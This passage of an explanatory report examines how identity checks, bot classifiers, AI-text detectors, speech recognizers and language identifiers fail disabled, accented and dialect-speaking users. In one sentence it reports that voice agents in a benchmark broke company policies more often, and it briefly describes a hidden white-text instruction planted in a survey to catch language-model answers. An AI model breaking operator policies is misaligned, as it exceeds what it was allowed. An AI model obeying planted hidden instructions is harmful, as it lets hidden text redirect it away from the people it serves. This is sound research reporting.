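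The interviews are more useful than the Reddit posts, of which 91 concerned fraud and impersonation and only four concerned screen readers or CAPTCHAs. Oommen and Sharma acknowledge that many of the login problems in the posts also affect sighted people.

Small flaws caused some of the failures. One woman requested a one-time code and left the page to read it in her email. When she returned, she had to enter everything again and the site sent a new code, which trapped her in a loop. Another woman couldn't tell whether her login had worked because nothing on the page confirmed it. A third participant had to turn off his screen reader to find a signature box, sign without any feedback, and then turn the screen reader back on.

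Photographing an identity card caused more serious trouble. Software rejects a picture that is badly framed or blurred, and a blind person can't see what went wrong. One participant tried several times, failed, and lost online access to her benefit letters. Another took the photo and then used text recognition or an AI tool to check that it showed the correct side. So the task is possible, but he had to get feedback from another tool that the service should have given him.

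Whether a blind user could complete a face check alone depended on its design. Participants could use Apple's Face ID by themselves because it guides the user with sound and vibration. ID.me, which verifies people for the US Social Security Administration, relied on visual cues in its face check, and a blind user needed sighted help. A rule that simply requires or forbids face checks would treat both designs the same.

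People who fail such a check rarely give up, because they need the benefit. They turn to other channels, which are often less secure:

| Channel | What participants described |
|---|---|
| Office kiosk | The buttons have no raised markings, so a friend reads the screen and the blind person says her Social Security number aloud |
| Sighted helper | Staff, volunteers or strangers on a video app see private details |
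| Post | Large envelopes full of personal information sit in shared hallways |
| Phone | It is often the most accessible channel, but criminals can now clone voices |

A check meant to prevent fraud can therefore expose blind people to more of it. Phone verification has also become less dependable. In early 2025 the Social Security Administration stopped verifying people by phone for many services, leaving them the website or an office visit. After protests, it let people apply for disability benefits and Medicare without an office visit.

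The agencies do face a real threat from generative AI, which can produce faces, voices and forged documents, and many of the participants themselves wanted stronger biometric checks. Several favoured fingerprints, which a person can give by touch. They also wanted more than one way to verify their identity, since no single method works for everyone. One participant had once verified herself without trouble on a video call, where a trained agent told her how to hold the document.

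The study had too few interviewees to show what proportion of blind people fail. One participant who used government services reported no difficulty. Oommen and Sharma did not test Persona or any AI assistant. But Persona requires similar pictures, so its success with blind users will depend largely on whether they can follow its guidance without sight. An adult who fails OpenAI's check can still use a restricted version of ChatGPT. If a government put its assistant behind a sign-in like ID.me's, a blind person who failed could not use the assistant at all.

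### Accounts mistaken for bots

Other classifiers judge only whether a human runs an account. The best-known example is Botometer, which researchers used for years to count bots on Twitter. Its developers trained it on accounts that people had labelled "bot" or "human". It combined more than 1,000 features of an account, such as its creation date and how often it tweeted, into a score from 0 to 1. Most researchers counted any account above 0.5 as a bot.

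In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) report a test of this threshold on accounts that undoubtedly belonged to people. In April 2018, Botometer labelled 47% of the members of the US Congress on Twitter as bots. In May 2019 the figure was 0.4%, possibly because the developers had added those accounts to the training data as examples of humans. Botometer mislabelled a much larger share of the other groups tested that month.

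| Accounts of known humans, May 2019 | Labelled as bots |
|---|---|
| NASA-related accounts | 10.5% |
| Nobel laureates | 12% |
| Female directors | 14% |
| Reuters journalists | 17.7% |
| UN Women staff | 21.9% |
| Staff of the German news agency dpa | 35.9% |

If the developers did add Congress to the training data, the 0.4% figure is weak evidence of how Botometer performs on other people's accounts, because fixing a well-known failure can leave others in place. Botometer also missed many real bots, including 61% of those in one public collection.

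Gallwitz and Kreil trace part of the problem to the threshold. Suppose *p* is the share of accounts that are bots. To make the fewest errors, a classifier should label an account a bot only if its features are more than (1 − *p*)/*p* times as common among bots as among humans. If half of all accounts are bots, that ratio is 1, so slightly bot-like behaviour is enough. If 15% are bots, it is about 5.7, and if 1% are bots, it is 99. To choose a threshold, the researchers therefore had to assume the share of bots they were trying to measure.

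The pair also repeated a study of the Twitter followers of German political parties. Botometer labelled 52% of the followers as bots at a strict threshold of 0.76, and would have labelled 67% at the usual 0.5. The pair inspected 109 of the flagged accounts by hand, along with accounts from other research. Among hundreds of accounts, they found a few that automated some posts but no social bots, which are automated accounts that pose as people to sway opinion.

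Botometer was a research tool on one social network, so a senator it mislabelled as a bot could still tweet. A service that used such a score to decide who gets access would have turned mislabelled users away.

### Detectors and learners' English

Detectors of machine-written text can mistake a person's writing for a machine's. Many of them use perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts each next word. Machine-written text tends to be predictable and so has low perplexity. But someone writing in a second language may stick to common words and simple sentences, which are also predictable.

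*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones as AI-written. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and all seven flagged 18 of them.

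To test the explanation, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite the TOEFL essays with a native speaker's vocabulary. The average false positive rate fell to 12%. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays instead, the rate for those essays rose to 57%. This is good evidence that word choice drives much of the error. A learner could therefore avoid a false accusation by having ChatGPT revise their essay. Cheats can also use ChatGPT to evade detection. One request for more literary language cut detection of ChatGPT's own essays from 100% to 13%.

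The study was small, however, and most of its detectors relied on GPT-2, a language model that was already old. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese education forum and the others from an American school dataset, so the two groups of writers differed in more than their native language.

*Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at a conference in July 2026, reports a much larger test. It ran 16 detectors on 41,743 essays by American students in grades 6 to 12, including 10,664 by students still learning English. Most detectors were more likely to flag the learners' essays, which supports the earlier finding, but the effect was usually small. The average scores of learners and other students differed by 0.13 to 0.18 on three detectors and by less than 0.05 on the other 13.

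The researchers also adjusted for each essay's length and perplexity, which shows whether a detector treats learners differently from other students who write similarly. This may understate the harm. If a detector flags learners because their wording is predictable, the adjustment attributes that part of the error to perplexity. After the adjustment, being a learner still had a statistically significant effect on four detectors that was also large enough to meet the researchers' criterion.

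In a separate test, three of those four detectors were little better than guessing, or worse than guessing, at telling human essays from machine-written ones. The most accurate detector, Desklib, showed almost no gap between learners and others. Across all 16, more accurate detectors tended to show less bias, so the 61% from 2023 is a poor guide to how good detectors perform now.

The averages do not show how results differed between White and non-White learners. Seven detectors flagged non-White learners significantly more often than everybody else, while only one did so for White learners. Some of that contrast may come from sample size, because a gap is harder to establish in a small group. There were 9,443 non-White learners and only 1,221 White ones. Three human experts showed no significant bias, but they were right only 45% to 53% of the time, which is about the rate expected from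 guessing.

Good results on school essays may not carry over to other writing. *BAID* (2025), a set of tests for bias in detectors, also evaluated Desklib, which scored about 0.9 out of 1 on essays from most ethnic groups but 0.27 on texts in African American English. Desklib also scored only 0.46 on standard English texts from another part of the tests, so dialect may not explain the whole drop.

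*Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) cites research on a large dataset in which carefully built detectors were not necessarily biased against non-native writers, but it warns that accuracy drops sharply on short texts. Most questions to an assistant and most survey answers are much shorter than an essay.

The task a writer is given can change a detector's verdict. In *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, Kirichenko (2026) had language models write Russian texts on the same subjects under differently worded instructions, then scored the texts with four methods. Changing the wording made the texts look less machine-written by three methods and more machine-written by the fourth. People who fill in a rigid form have little choice of wording, so a detector could plausibly mistake the form's style for a machine's.

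Commercial detectors may do better than open ones. Kirichenko describes an audit by Jabarian and Imas in which open detectors mistook up to 78% of human text for machine text. One commercial system could still detect machine writing when the auditors allowed it to misclassify at most one in 200 human texts. An operator can't assume that its own detector would pass the same test.

### Screening surveys and public submissions

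Chatbot operators rarely screen input with AI-text detectors, since they have little reason to care whether users wrote their own questions. The detectors matter more where an organisation wants to hear from people. Surveys are the clearest case, because researchers pay for human answers and some participants now have a language model write them.

Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, list commercial text detectors such as GPTZero among the tools that can screen answers after a survey closes. They warn that these products lack transparency and may fail on new models. In their own pilot, 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. Some answers were obviously written by a language model, but copying alone doesn't prove that an answer was. A participant who reads English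 poorly may paste the question into a translator, and Rilla and colleagues recognise that some people use language models innocently in this way.

The main study added several other checks. Two CAPTCHA checkpoints stopped 0.2% of participants, and 2.7% got a low score from an invisible bot check. The survey blocked copying and pasting, which 4.7% attempted. It also contained an instruction to use the word "hazelnut", written in white text that people couldn't see but a program would read. Sixteen participants (1.6%) included the word in their answers, and only two of them had a low score on the bot check. A few participants passed every check but gave identical nonsensical answers.

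A trap that hides an instruction in white text seems to avoid the problems of text detectors, since it doesn't depend on writing style. But a screen reader may read the instruction aloud, so a blind participant could follow it. Researchers could ask the people they catch whether they used a screen reader before discarding their answers.

A government could screen replies to a public consultation in the same way, then have a language model summarise the rest. Suppose 1,000 people reply, 200 of them in a second language, and the detector wrongly flags 10% of those 200 and 2% of the others. It would remove 20 replies from second-language writers and 16 from everybody else. Even a perfect summary of the remaining 964 could under-report what the second-language writers think.

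## Speech recognition

When a person speaks to an assistant, other software must turn the speech into text before a detector of machine-written text can examine it. That software finds the speech in the audio, decides when the speaker has finished, transcribes the recording, and sometimes discards the transcript because it looks unreliable. Each step can lose part of what the person said.

### Detecting speech

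Smart speakers wait for a wake word such as "Alexa" before they process a request, and some people who stutter have trouble activating them. Lea, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement*, surveyed 61 people who stutter in the United States. Twenty-five said wake words worked for them only sometimes, rarely or never. One wanted to change the wake word to something easier to say, but popular devices offer at most a few choices.

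Many voice systems also use a voice activity detector, a small classifier that labels short slices of audio as speech or non-speech. The system then ignores or deletes the non-speech, which saves computing and keeps out background noise, but a weak voice can resemble noise. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (Nadrchal, Swain and colleagues, 2026) describes a recognizer built for a Czech teenager who has an opening in the windpipe and severe dysarthria, which makes it hard to control the muscles used for speech. A ready-made detector could not reliably tell the teenager's voice from other sounds, so the researchers trained a new one on about 18 minutes of labelled audio.

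Detectors can also delete the silence in a silent block, when a person who stutters is trying to say a word but no sound comes out. Pattanayak, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Preprocessing Effects on Stuttering Detection*, ran 8,000 podcast clips through a voice detector, which removed 78% of the silence and 41% of the total duration. This made a second classifier much worse at finding blocks, although adjusting its threshold restored most of its score. The experiment didn't involve a speech recognizer, and deleting silence may not harm a transcript. But it would be a problem for a service designed to detect blocks and give the speaker more time.

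### Deciding that the speaker has finished

The turn detector, which researchers often call an endpointer, relies largely on how much silence has followed the last word. Waiting longer interrupts fewer people but delays every reply, and developers mostly tune the wait using speech from fluent speakers.

Suppose a service ends a turn after 0.8 seconds of silence. A caller who stutters says "I need to change my", blocks silently for 1.2 seconds, and then says "address". The turn ends before she finishes, so the recognizer gets a clear recording of an incomplete request. A two-second wait would have let her finish, but every caller would then wait 1.2 seconds longer for each answer.

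Interruptions were the most common reason people in Lea and colleagues' survey gave for not using voice assistants more, chosen by 36 of the 59 who answered. Twenty-five participants said assistants cut them off often or always. One of them said this created "a sense of having to rush which makes my speech worse", so an interruption can also make the next attempt harder.

Some phones let the user hold down a button while she speaks, so that she controls when the recording ends instead of relying on the endpointer. All 27 participants whose devices had this feature found it useful. It is a simple fix, but it won't suit people who can't hold down a button.

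Voice agents can also miss very short answers. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents with simulated callers, and many of the cascade agents often failed to respond when the caller said only a word or two or spelled something out. A caller who has to spell her name to confirm it could get stuck, even if the recognizer handles her longer sentences well.

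### Word error rate

Word error rate is the standard measure of a transcript's accuracy. To calculate it, an evaluator lines up the transcript with a careful human one and counts the wrong words (substitutions, *S*), missing words (deletions, *D*) and added words (insertions, *I*). If the person spoke *N* words, the word error rate is (*S* + *D* + *I*)/*N*.

For example, suppose a caller says "please do not cancel my appointment on Friday", which is eight words.

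| Transcript | Errors | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| please do cancel my appointment on Friday | "not" is missing | 1/8 = 12.5% |
| um please do not cancel the appointment Friday | "um" is added, "my" is wrong, "on" is missing | 3/8 = 37.5% |

The first transcript has the better score, but it reverses the caller's request. The second would probably get her the right result, despite having three times as many errors.

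The rate can also exceed 100%, because a recognizer can add more words than the person spoke. OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3, a widely used recognizer, exceeded 100% on the Czech teenager's speech and got no words right.

Codes and names cause similar trouble. Bogavelli and colleagues note that a transcript with one wrong character in a confirmation code can score almost perfectly and still be useless. In Korean, one written character often carries a meaning of its own. In an example from *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades* (Jung and Choi, 2026), a single wrong character turned a question about the calendar of the Qing dynasty into one about the "first dynasty". Jung and Choi found 1,206 transcripts with exactly one wrong character. A language model answered 53% of those questions exactly right, compared with 73% when it was given the original text of the whole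 question set. Some of that difference may come from the questions themselves, since questions with hard names are probably both easier to mishear and harder to answer.

The evaluator also has to decide what a correct transcript looks like. If a person says "I, I, I want to book", a verbatim transcript keeps all three "I"s and an intended transcript keeps only one. *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs* (Toyin, Apampa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 40 people who stutter and 30 speech-language pathologists. The pathologists preferred verbatim transcripts, which they need for assessment, while people who stutter favoured intended ones. An assistant needs the intended version, so a recognizer that scores well on verbatim transcripts may still be a poor choice.

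### Race and accent

The best-known evidence of unequal error rates is now several years old. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020) tested services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 White Americans. The average word error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for White speakers. Transcripts with an error rate above 0.5, which can be considered unusable, made up 23% of those for Black speakers and 1.6% of those for White speakers.

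To find the cause, the researchers compared identical short phrases spoken by Black and White speakers. The error rates for Black speakers were still about twice as high, which suggests that the gap comes from pronunciation and rhythm rather than vocabulary or grammar. The Black speakers lived in the eastern United States and the White speakers in California, so region could explain some of the gap. However, error rates rose with the number of African American dialect features a speaker used. In Rochester, New York, where Black speakers used few of these features, their error rates were close to those of the White speakers in California.

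Recognizers have improved a great deal since then. *Connecting the Dots*, by Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, tested whether the gaps have also narrowed, using 16 recognizers released between 2021 and 2025. In each of eight datasets, it compared a standard American or British accent with the minority accent that had the highest average error rate. The gap shrank significantly over time in only two datasets.

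Even those two results are not very encouraging. In one dataset, the recognizer that did best on Vietnamese-accented English still had a gap of 10 percentage points. In the other, which compares southern English and Irish accents, the gap had started to grow again, and with the newest recognizer it was back to the average for the whole period.

The study can't rule out slow progress, because with only 16 recognizers, a modest improvement could easily fail to reach statistical significance. One of the eight datasets also had no suitable standard-accent recording, so one of the researchers made a single recording for it.

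The study also found that a newer recognizer can be much worse for some people. In one case, the error rate for people with a Nkore accent rose by 65 percentage points between one recognizer and the next one released. The two were different companies' products, and the later one came from a Meta project to cover more than 1,000 languages, so nobody had promised an upgrade. But an operator could easily switch recognizers to gain extra languages and not notice the higher error rate for these callers. Developers often don't check for this either. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations that Metzger and colleagues found in developers' own technical reports considered different accents at all.

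*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues) was published in 2025 but tested services from Amazon, Apple, Google and IBM as they were in 2022. It used 16 speakers from the Pacific Northwest, four from each of four ethnic groups. Average error rates were 15% for White speakers, 20% for Black speakers, 21% for Yakama speakers and 23% for ChicanX speakers.

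The averages combine companies with very different results. IBM's service had the same error rate for Black and White speakers (21%) but reached 35% for ChicanX speakers. Amazon's stayed between 7% and 13% for every group. The participants read single words inside the phrase "write ... today", which gives a recognizer almost no context for choosing between words such as "cot" and "caught". Ordinary requests would provide more context.

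In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested nine openly available models on about 43,000 recordings, including one set in which Americans from seven ethnic groups read from the same prompts. Black speakers had the highest error rate on every model, although on Whisper-large-v3 their rate was too close to White speakers' rate to establish a difference.

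Five of the nine models use a large language model to write the transcript. This did not make results worse for Black speakers, which the researchers had thought possible because language models learn mostly from standard written English. One of the five had the smallest ethnic gap of any reasonably accurate model.

| | What people said | White speakers | Black speakers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
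| Koenecke and colleagues, average of five services | Interviews | 19% | 35% | 1.8 |
| Scott and colleagues, average of four services | Single words in a fixed phrase | 15% | 20% | 1.3 |
| Ginjala and colleagues, most accurate model | Prompted sentences | 2.8% | 8.5% | 3.0 |

These figures don't show a trend, because conversation is much harder to transcribe than a prompted sentence. The ratio of Black to White speakers' error rates can also mislead when used alone. The model in the last row, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, had the lowest error rate for Black speakers of all nine models, but also the largest relative gap between Black and White speakers. An operator who chose by ratio would pick the oldest design, which had a much smaller relative gap but served everyone badly, getting 41.6% of Black speakers' words wrong.

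### Invented words

Some transcription errors are words the speaker never said. Ginjala and colleagues tested three sizes of Whisper on 511 recordings of people with Indian accents. The largest made more errors than the smallest (19.0% against 17.6%), mainly because it added words. It inserted 9.6 words for every 100 spoken, compared with about one per 100 for American accents. All five models built on large language models inserted fewer than 3.1 per 100 on the same recordings.

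Many of the insertions were loops of repeated words. In one, a sentence about an unpopular officer came out as "the 1st day of the 1st day of the 1st day of". A person or a simple program could spot that. Another speaker said "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys", and Whisper wrote "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". That sentence reads naturally, so a language model that received it would get no obvious sign that it was wrong. About 9% of the insertions were invented content like this.

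Silence can cause a recognizer to invent words. When the researchers added silence equal to a quarter of each recording's length, the smallest Whisper model's error rate roughly quadrupled for African accents but barely changed for Canadian ones. The effect didn't grow steadily with more silence. An endpointer that waits longer lets more people finish, but it may also pass on more silence, which some recognizers may fill with invented words, more often for some accents than others. Voice detectors, which cause problems elsewhere, might help here by deleting the silence first. An operator would have to test the endpointer, voice detector and recognizer together.

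### Discarding uncertain transcripts

A speech recognizer can assign a probability to each piece of its transcript. Some systems average these probabilities and discard the text if the average falls below a threshold. Nadrchal and colleagues set the threshold at 0.712 to remove noise that the voice detector had misclassified as speech.

They chose that threshold, along with their other settings, to minimise the error rate on recordings of the system's only intended user. A general service has to use one threshold for everybody. People whose speech differs from the training data probably get lower probabilities, so the service would discard more of their requests, including some that it had transcribed correctly.

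Minimising the error rate also doesn't always help the speaker. If a system discards an eight-word request, all eight words count as missing and the error rate is 100%, whereas keeping a transcript with eight wrong words and four added ones gives a rate of 150%. Tuning will therefore favour discarding the worst transcripts. This helps a caller if the service then asks her to repeat herself, but if it says nothing, she may not know whether it is still working on her answer. Invented sentences may still get through, because fluent text can have a high average probability even when it is wrong.

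A company can also make its recognizer look more accurate by leaving discarded requests out of its tests. Suppose 100 people make requests of equal length and the recognizer discards ten. If the transcripts of the other 90 have an average error rate of 5%, the company can report 5%. Counting every word of the ten discarded requests as an error would raise the rate to 14.5%.

### Adapting a recognizer to disabled speakers

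Lea and colleagues at Apple also collected recordings from 91 people who stutter, 53 of whom had taken the survey. Each person recorded at least 121 commands and messages. A consumer recognizer worked reasonably well for some people with a mild stutter. For people with a moderate or severe stutter, its word error rate ranged from 13.6% to 49.2%, and the endpointer could cut off more than a fifth of what they said.

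The researchers then made three changes:

| Change | Problem it addressed |
|---|---|
| Tune the endpointer on stuttered speech | Cutting people off |
| Tune the decoder, which chooses among possible transcripts, on stuttered speech | Wrong words |
| Remove repeated words and similar disfluencies from the finished transcript | Stuttering that appears in the text |

Cut-offs fell by 79.1%, so a system that used to interrupt someone 20 times in 100 commands would now do so about four times. For people with a moderate or severe stutter, the word error rate fell from 25.4% to 9.9%. Pattanayak and colleagues credit both gains to the endpointer, but the original study changed the endpointer to reduce cut-offs and made two other changes to improve the transcript. A service that only allows longer pauses is therefore unlikely to get the full improvement in accuracy.

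All three changes work on top of an existing recognizer and need relatively little new data, so other companies could probably make similar ones. The participants recorded their commands alone in a quiet place, and a caller who feels rushed or has strangers listening may stutter more. A crude rule that cleans up transcripts by deleting repeated words could also remove a digit from a phone number with two fives in a row.

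Training a recognizer on one person's speech can help even when a standard recognizer fails completely. Nadrchal and colleagues collected nearly 38 hours of the Czech teenager's speech over 137 sessions. On a set of short recordings, their system got 57% of characters wrong, while four of the teenager's assistants averaged 71%. An error rate of 57% is very high, and the assistants normally have lip movements and context to help them, but the teenager still found the system useful. Most people could not spend that much time recording, and few services would let them use their own recognizer.

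Most research on stuttered speech aims to identify or classify stuttering, as did 170 of the 228 papers that Toyin and colleagues reviewed. While 152 papers covered English, only five covered Hindi, so Hindi speakers who stutter can expect little help from this research soon.

### What recognition errors do to a task

A language model can often work out what a person meant despite a few wrong words, so a higher error rate doesn't always mean a worse answer. Bogavelli and colleagues measured task completion directly with EVA-Bench, a benchmark of 213 tasks such as rebooking a flight. An agent completes a task only if it leaves the company's database in exactly the right state. They tested 12 systems: seven cascades, three models that take in and produce audio, and two hybrids that take in audio but use separate software to speak.

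They then repeated 90 of the tasks under harder conditions.

| Condition | Average change in tasks completed, cascades | Direct audio models |
|---|---|---|
| French accent | 10 points fewer | No significant loss of accuracy |
| Coffee shop noise | 10 points fewer | 4 points fewer |
| Accent and noise | 19 points fewer | Within 5 points |

The worst cascade lost 17 points from the caller's accent alone.

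However, the callers were simulated, with a language model deciding what to say and a synthetic voice saying it. For the accented condition, the researchers switched to a different voice from the same provider's library rather than adding an accent to the original one, and informally asked native French speakers whether it sounded realistic. Some of the 10 points could therefore come from other features of the new voice, such as pitch or speed. The experiment also tested only a French accent, so it can't show whether Indian or Nigerian callers would lose more or less.

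Names and codes seem to cause many of the failures. Cascades that transcribed fewer than 70% of these details correctly completed 37% of tasks on average, while the others completed 60%. This is weak evidence, because there were only seven cascades and a company that buys a good recognizer may also buy a better language model. But the explanation is plausible, since one wrong letter in a booking code can make a task fail even if the agent understands everything else.

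Warning the language model about errors doesn't seem to solve the problem. Jung and Choi told four models that the question came from a speech recognizer and might contain mistakes. The two larger models' results changed by less than one percentage point, and the two smaller ones did slightly worse, one by 3.5 points. A general warning doesn't identify which word is wrong, so marking the doubtful words, as FarmerChat's designers propose, might work better.

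### Direct audio as a remedy

Transcripts can lose information, so one solution is to give the model the audio directly. Jung and Choi compared a cascade, which transcribes speech and passes the text to a language model, with an audio model built on nearly the same language model. On clean speech, the cascade answered 72.3% of questions exactly right and the audio model 76.1%. In the heaviest noise, the cascade's score fell to 45.6% and the audio model's to 55.5%.

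Not all of that advantage comes from avoiding transcription errors. When the cascade's language model received the original typed question, it scored 72.9%, still below the audio model's score on clean speech, so the audio model was apparently better at the task itself. However, its lead grew from about four points to ten as the noise got worse, which more strongly suggests that direct audio preserved something the transcripts lost. The speech was synthetic and came from a single voice, so the experiment did not test the effect of accents.

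EVA-Bench covers an accent, but only three of its systems were fully direct. A small loss could also fail to reach statistical significance, especially with 90 tasks. A system that performs equally well with and without an accent can still be a bad choice. In clear conditions, the best direct model and the best cascade each completed about 74% of tasks, while the other two direct models completed 47% and 35%. A French caller might do better with the best cascade, even after its accuracy drops, than with a weak model that performs equally for all callers.

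Direct models were better at taking turns, and callers completed more conversations with them. The models also broke the company's policies in a larger share of conversations, by about 25 percentage points. Longer conversations may explain part of that increase, since an agent that hangs up early has less time to break a rule.

A direct model still has to detect when the speaker has finished. The OpenAI models in EVA-Bench used a default setting that ends a turn after a period of silence, so a person who blocks could be cut off, as in a cascade. A direct model also has to compress the sound into a form it can process, which can also discard information. Among recognizers of similar size, Ginjala and colleagues found wider accent gaps in those that compressed the audio more. But the recognizers differed in other ways, and the pattern reversed for ethnicity, so this is only weak evidence about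 direct models.

On present evidence, direct audio is promising for callers whose accents a cascade handles badly. An operator should test it on recordings of real callers before switching. In the meantime, a better recognizer may bring much of the same benefit, since the two most robust cascades in EVA-Bench suffered mainly in conversational timing and flow rather than in accuracy.

### People who stop trying

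Error rates are measured on what people say to a system, so they leave out people who have stopped talking to it. In *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Liang and Wassink (2026) surveyed 215 speakers of under-represented American dialects in Atlanta, Miami Beach, Tucson and the Gulf Coast. When a system failed to recognise their speech, 82.8% repeated themselves and 49.8% stopped using the technology. In Tucson, where most participants were Native American, 80% stopped, though that is 20 of 25 people.

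The survey had no comparison group, and speakers of standard American English give up on voice assistants too. "Stop using technology" was one option in a list of ways to cope with a failure, so some people may have meant that they gave up on that one request. But everybody in the survey still used voice technology regularly, so people who had abandoned it for good weren't counted, and the true loss could be larger.

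Many participants changed how they spoke. Of the 129 people outside Atlanta, who saw a more detailed list, 71% slowed down and 73% spoke louder. One person on the Gulf Coast described putting on "my white voice" for Siri. Changing how one speaks takes effort and can distort a company's data. If callers imitate the accent that a recognizer handles best, the company's recordings will contain fewer examples of their normal speech, and the recognizer will seem to work better for them than it does.

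About a fifth of participants asked someone else to operate the device. That may be fine for playing music, but it is a poor way to ask about a medical problem or a benefit claim.

Repeated failures can also change how people feel about their own speech. In *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021) found that recognition errors made African American users feel "othered". Several people in Liang and Wassink's survey blamed themselves, even when they knew that the technology was at fault. "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language," said one participant in Atlanta. People who blame themselves have little reason to complain to the operator. Still, three-quarters of participants were willing to give voice samples to improve recognition of their dialects, so a company that needs such recordings could start by asking, and paying,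 the people its recognizer serves worst.

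## Language identification

A language identifier classifies text by language. A service may run one on typed questions or transcripts, then use the label to choose a translator, a model or the language of the reply. It may also discard text in languages it doesn't support. A wrong label can therefore lead to a useless answer even when the transcript is perfect.

### Scoring runs of letters

Most identifiers count short runs of characters, because each language uses them at different rates. The free and popular tool langid.py learned its rates largely from Wikipedia. Handler, Blodgett and O'Connor (2016), in *Visualizing textual models with in-text and word-as-pixel highlighting*, set out how such a tool compares two languages, here English and Irish:

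log [P(English | text) / P(Irish | text)] = log [P(English) / P(Irish)] + the sum, over all runs, of log [P(run | English) / P(run | Irish)]

The first term on the right is the prior, which represents how common each language is assumed to be before the tool processes any text. Each run then moves the total towards one language or the other. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the ratios, and multiplying is easier to follow by hand.

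Suppose a tool treats English and Irish as equally likely and reads "finna cook". ("Finna" is short for "fixing to" and means "about to" in African-American English.) The rates here are invented:

| Run | Per million runs in English | Per million runs in Irish | English to Irish |
|---|---|---|---|
| nna | 50 | 1,000 | 1 to 20 |
| ook | 500 | 100 | 5 to 1 |
| igh | 2,000 | 100 | 20 to 1 |

"Finna cook" contains the first two runs. Multiplying 1/20 by 5 gives 1/4, so the tool labels the text Irish by four to one. "Finna cook tonight" also contains "igh", which multiplies the result by 20, so the tool labels it English by five to one.

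A real tool has rates for thousands of runs of letters, but a short text may contain only a few of them. Handler and colleagues found that many tweets contained few of the runs langid.py uses, and suspected that its developers had chosen them to suit longer documents. The "nna" in "finna" made langid.py more likely to classify a tweet as Irish, and the "ao" in "lmao" made it more likely to choose Portuguese.

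The formula also cannot detect that a text fits none of the languages well, because it only compares them. It counts overlapping runs of letters such as "inn" and "nna" as separate evidence, so a few letters can produce an extreme score. Blodgett and O'Connor (2017), in *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*, give two English tweets that langid.py labelled Danish with more than 99.9% confidence. One was "Bored af den my phone finna die!!!" and the other began "he woke af smart af". "Af" is online slang for emphasis, and "den" is "then" spelled as many speakers of African-American English say it. Both are also common Danish words, which probably explains the label.

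### African-American English on Twitter

To find out how common such errors were, Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016, *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*) collected 59.2 million tweets sent from known US locations in 2013. They matched the tweets to neighbourhood census data and modelled which words went with which groups. They counted tweets as African-American-aligned if the model tied their wording strongly to Black neighbourhoods. The researchers didn't know any writer's race, so this label describes only wording and place.

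Langid.py labelled 13.2% of the African-American-aligned tweets as non-English, compared with 7.6% of the white-aligned ones. The researchers read 300 tweets that langid.py or Twitter's tool had labelled non-English and found that only three were clearly in another language.

Length could explain part of that gap, because short tweets are harder to label and the two groups' tweets differ in length. Blodgett and O'Connor therefore compared tweets of similar length. They drew 2,500 from each group in each of four length bands, 20,000 in all, and ran four identifiers on them. Nearly all the tweets they checked by hand were English, so they counted any label other than English as an error.

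| Tool | African-American-aligned, up to 5 words | White-aligned, up to 5 words | Gap in points | Gap, 6–10 words | Gap, 11–15 words | Gap, over 15 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| langid.py | 68.0% | 70.8% | 2.8 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 3.6 |
| IBM Watson | 62.8% | 77.9% | 15.1 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Microsoft Azure | 87.6% | 94.2% | 6.6 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Twitter | 54.0% | 73.7% | 19.7 | 4.0 | 0.3 | −3.4 |

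The percentages are the share of tweets that each tool labelled English. That share was higher for white-aligned tweets in every comparison but one. The exception was Twitter's tool on tweets of more than 15 words, where it labelled 98.5% of the African-American-aligned tweets and 95.1% of the white-aligned tweets English.

The choice of tool mattered at least as much as the dialect. Azure recognised a larger share of short African-American-aligned tweets than any other tool recognised of short white-aligned tweets. Langid.py had the smallest gap between the two groups on short tweets, but only because it missed about three in ten from each.

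An analyst who keeps only tweets labeled English would get a distorted picture of public opinion. If the African-American-aligned and white-aligned groups each sent 1,000 short tweets about a politician, the analyst using Twitter's labels would keep 540 from the first group and 737 from the second. The first group's opinions would then appear 27% less often, relative to the second's, than they should (540/737 ≈ 0.73). Blodgett and O'Connor admit that some of their team had filtered tweets this way in earlier work.

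These percentages are too old to apply to a current service. The Twitter labels date from 2013 and the other tests of commercial tools from 2017, and companies have presumably changed their identifiers since. Short text is more likely to remain a problem. In *Beyond Bilingual* (Bush, Minnaar and colleagues, 2026), 42 students in Curaçao and Aruba talked to chatbots built on GPT-5.5 or Llama 4 Maverick. Their messages averaged between 5.8 and 11.4 words, depending on the topic and the model. The chatbots kept asking questions, which encourages brief replies, and a first question to an assistant may well be longer. Still, a service that labels every message separately will have many short ones to label.

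### Languages missing from the list

An identifier can only choose among the languages its developers included. Commercial tools reliably recognise written text in a few hundred of the world's more than 7,000 languages, according to *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (Dent, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, 2026). A message in one of the others will get a wrong label or none, however long and carefully written it is.

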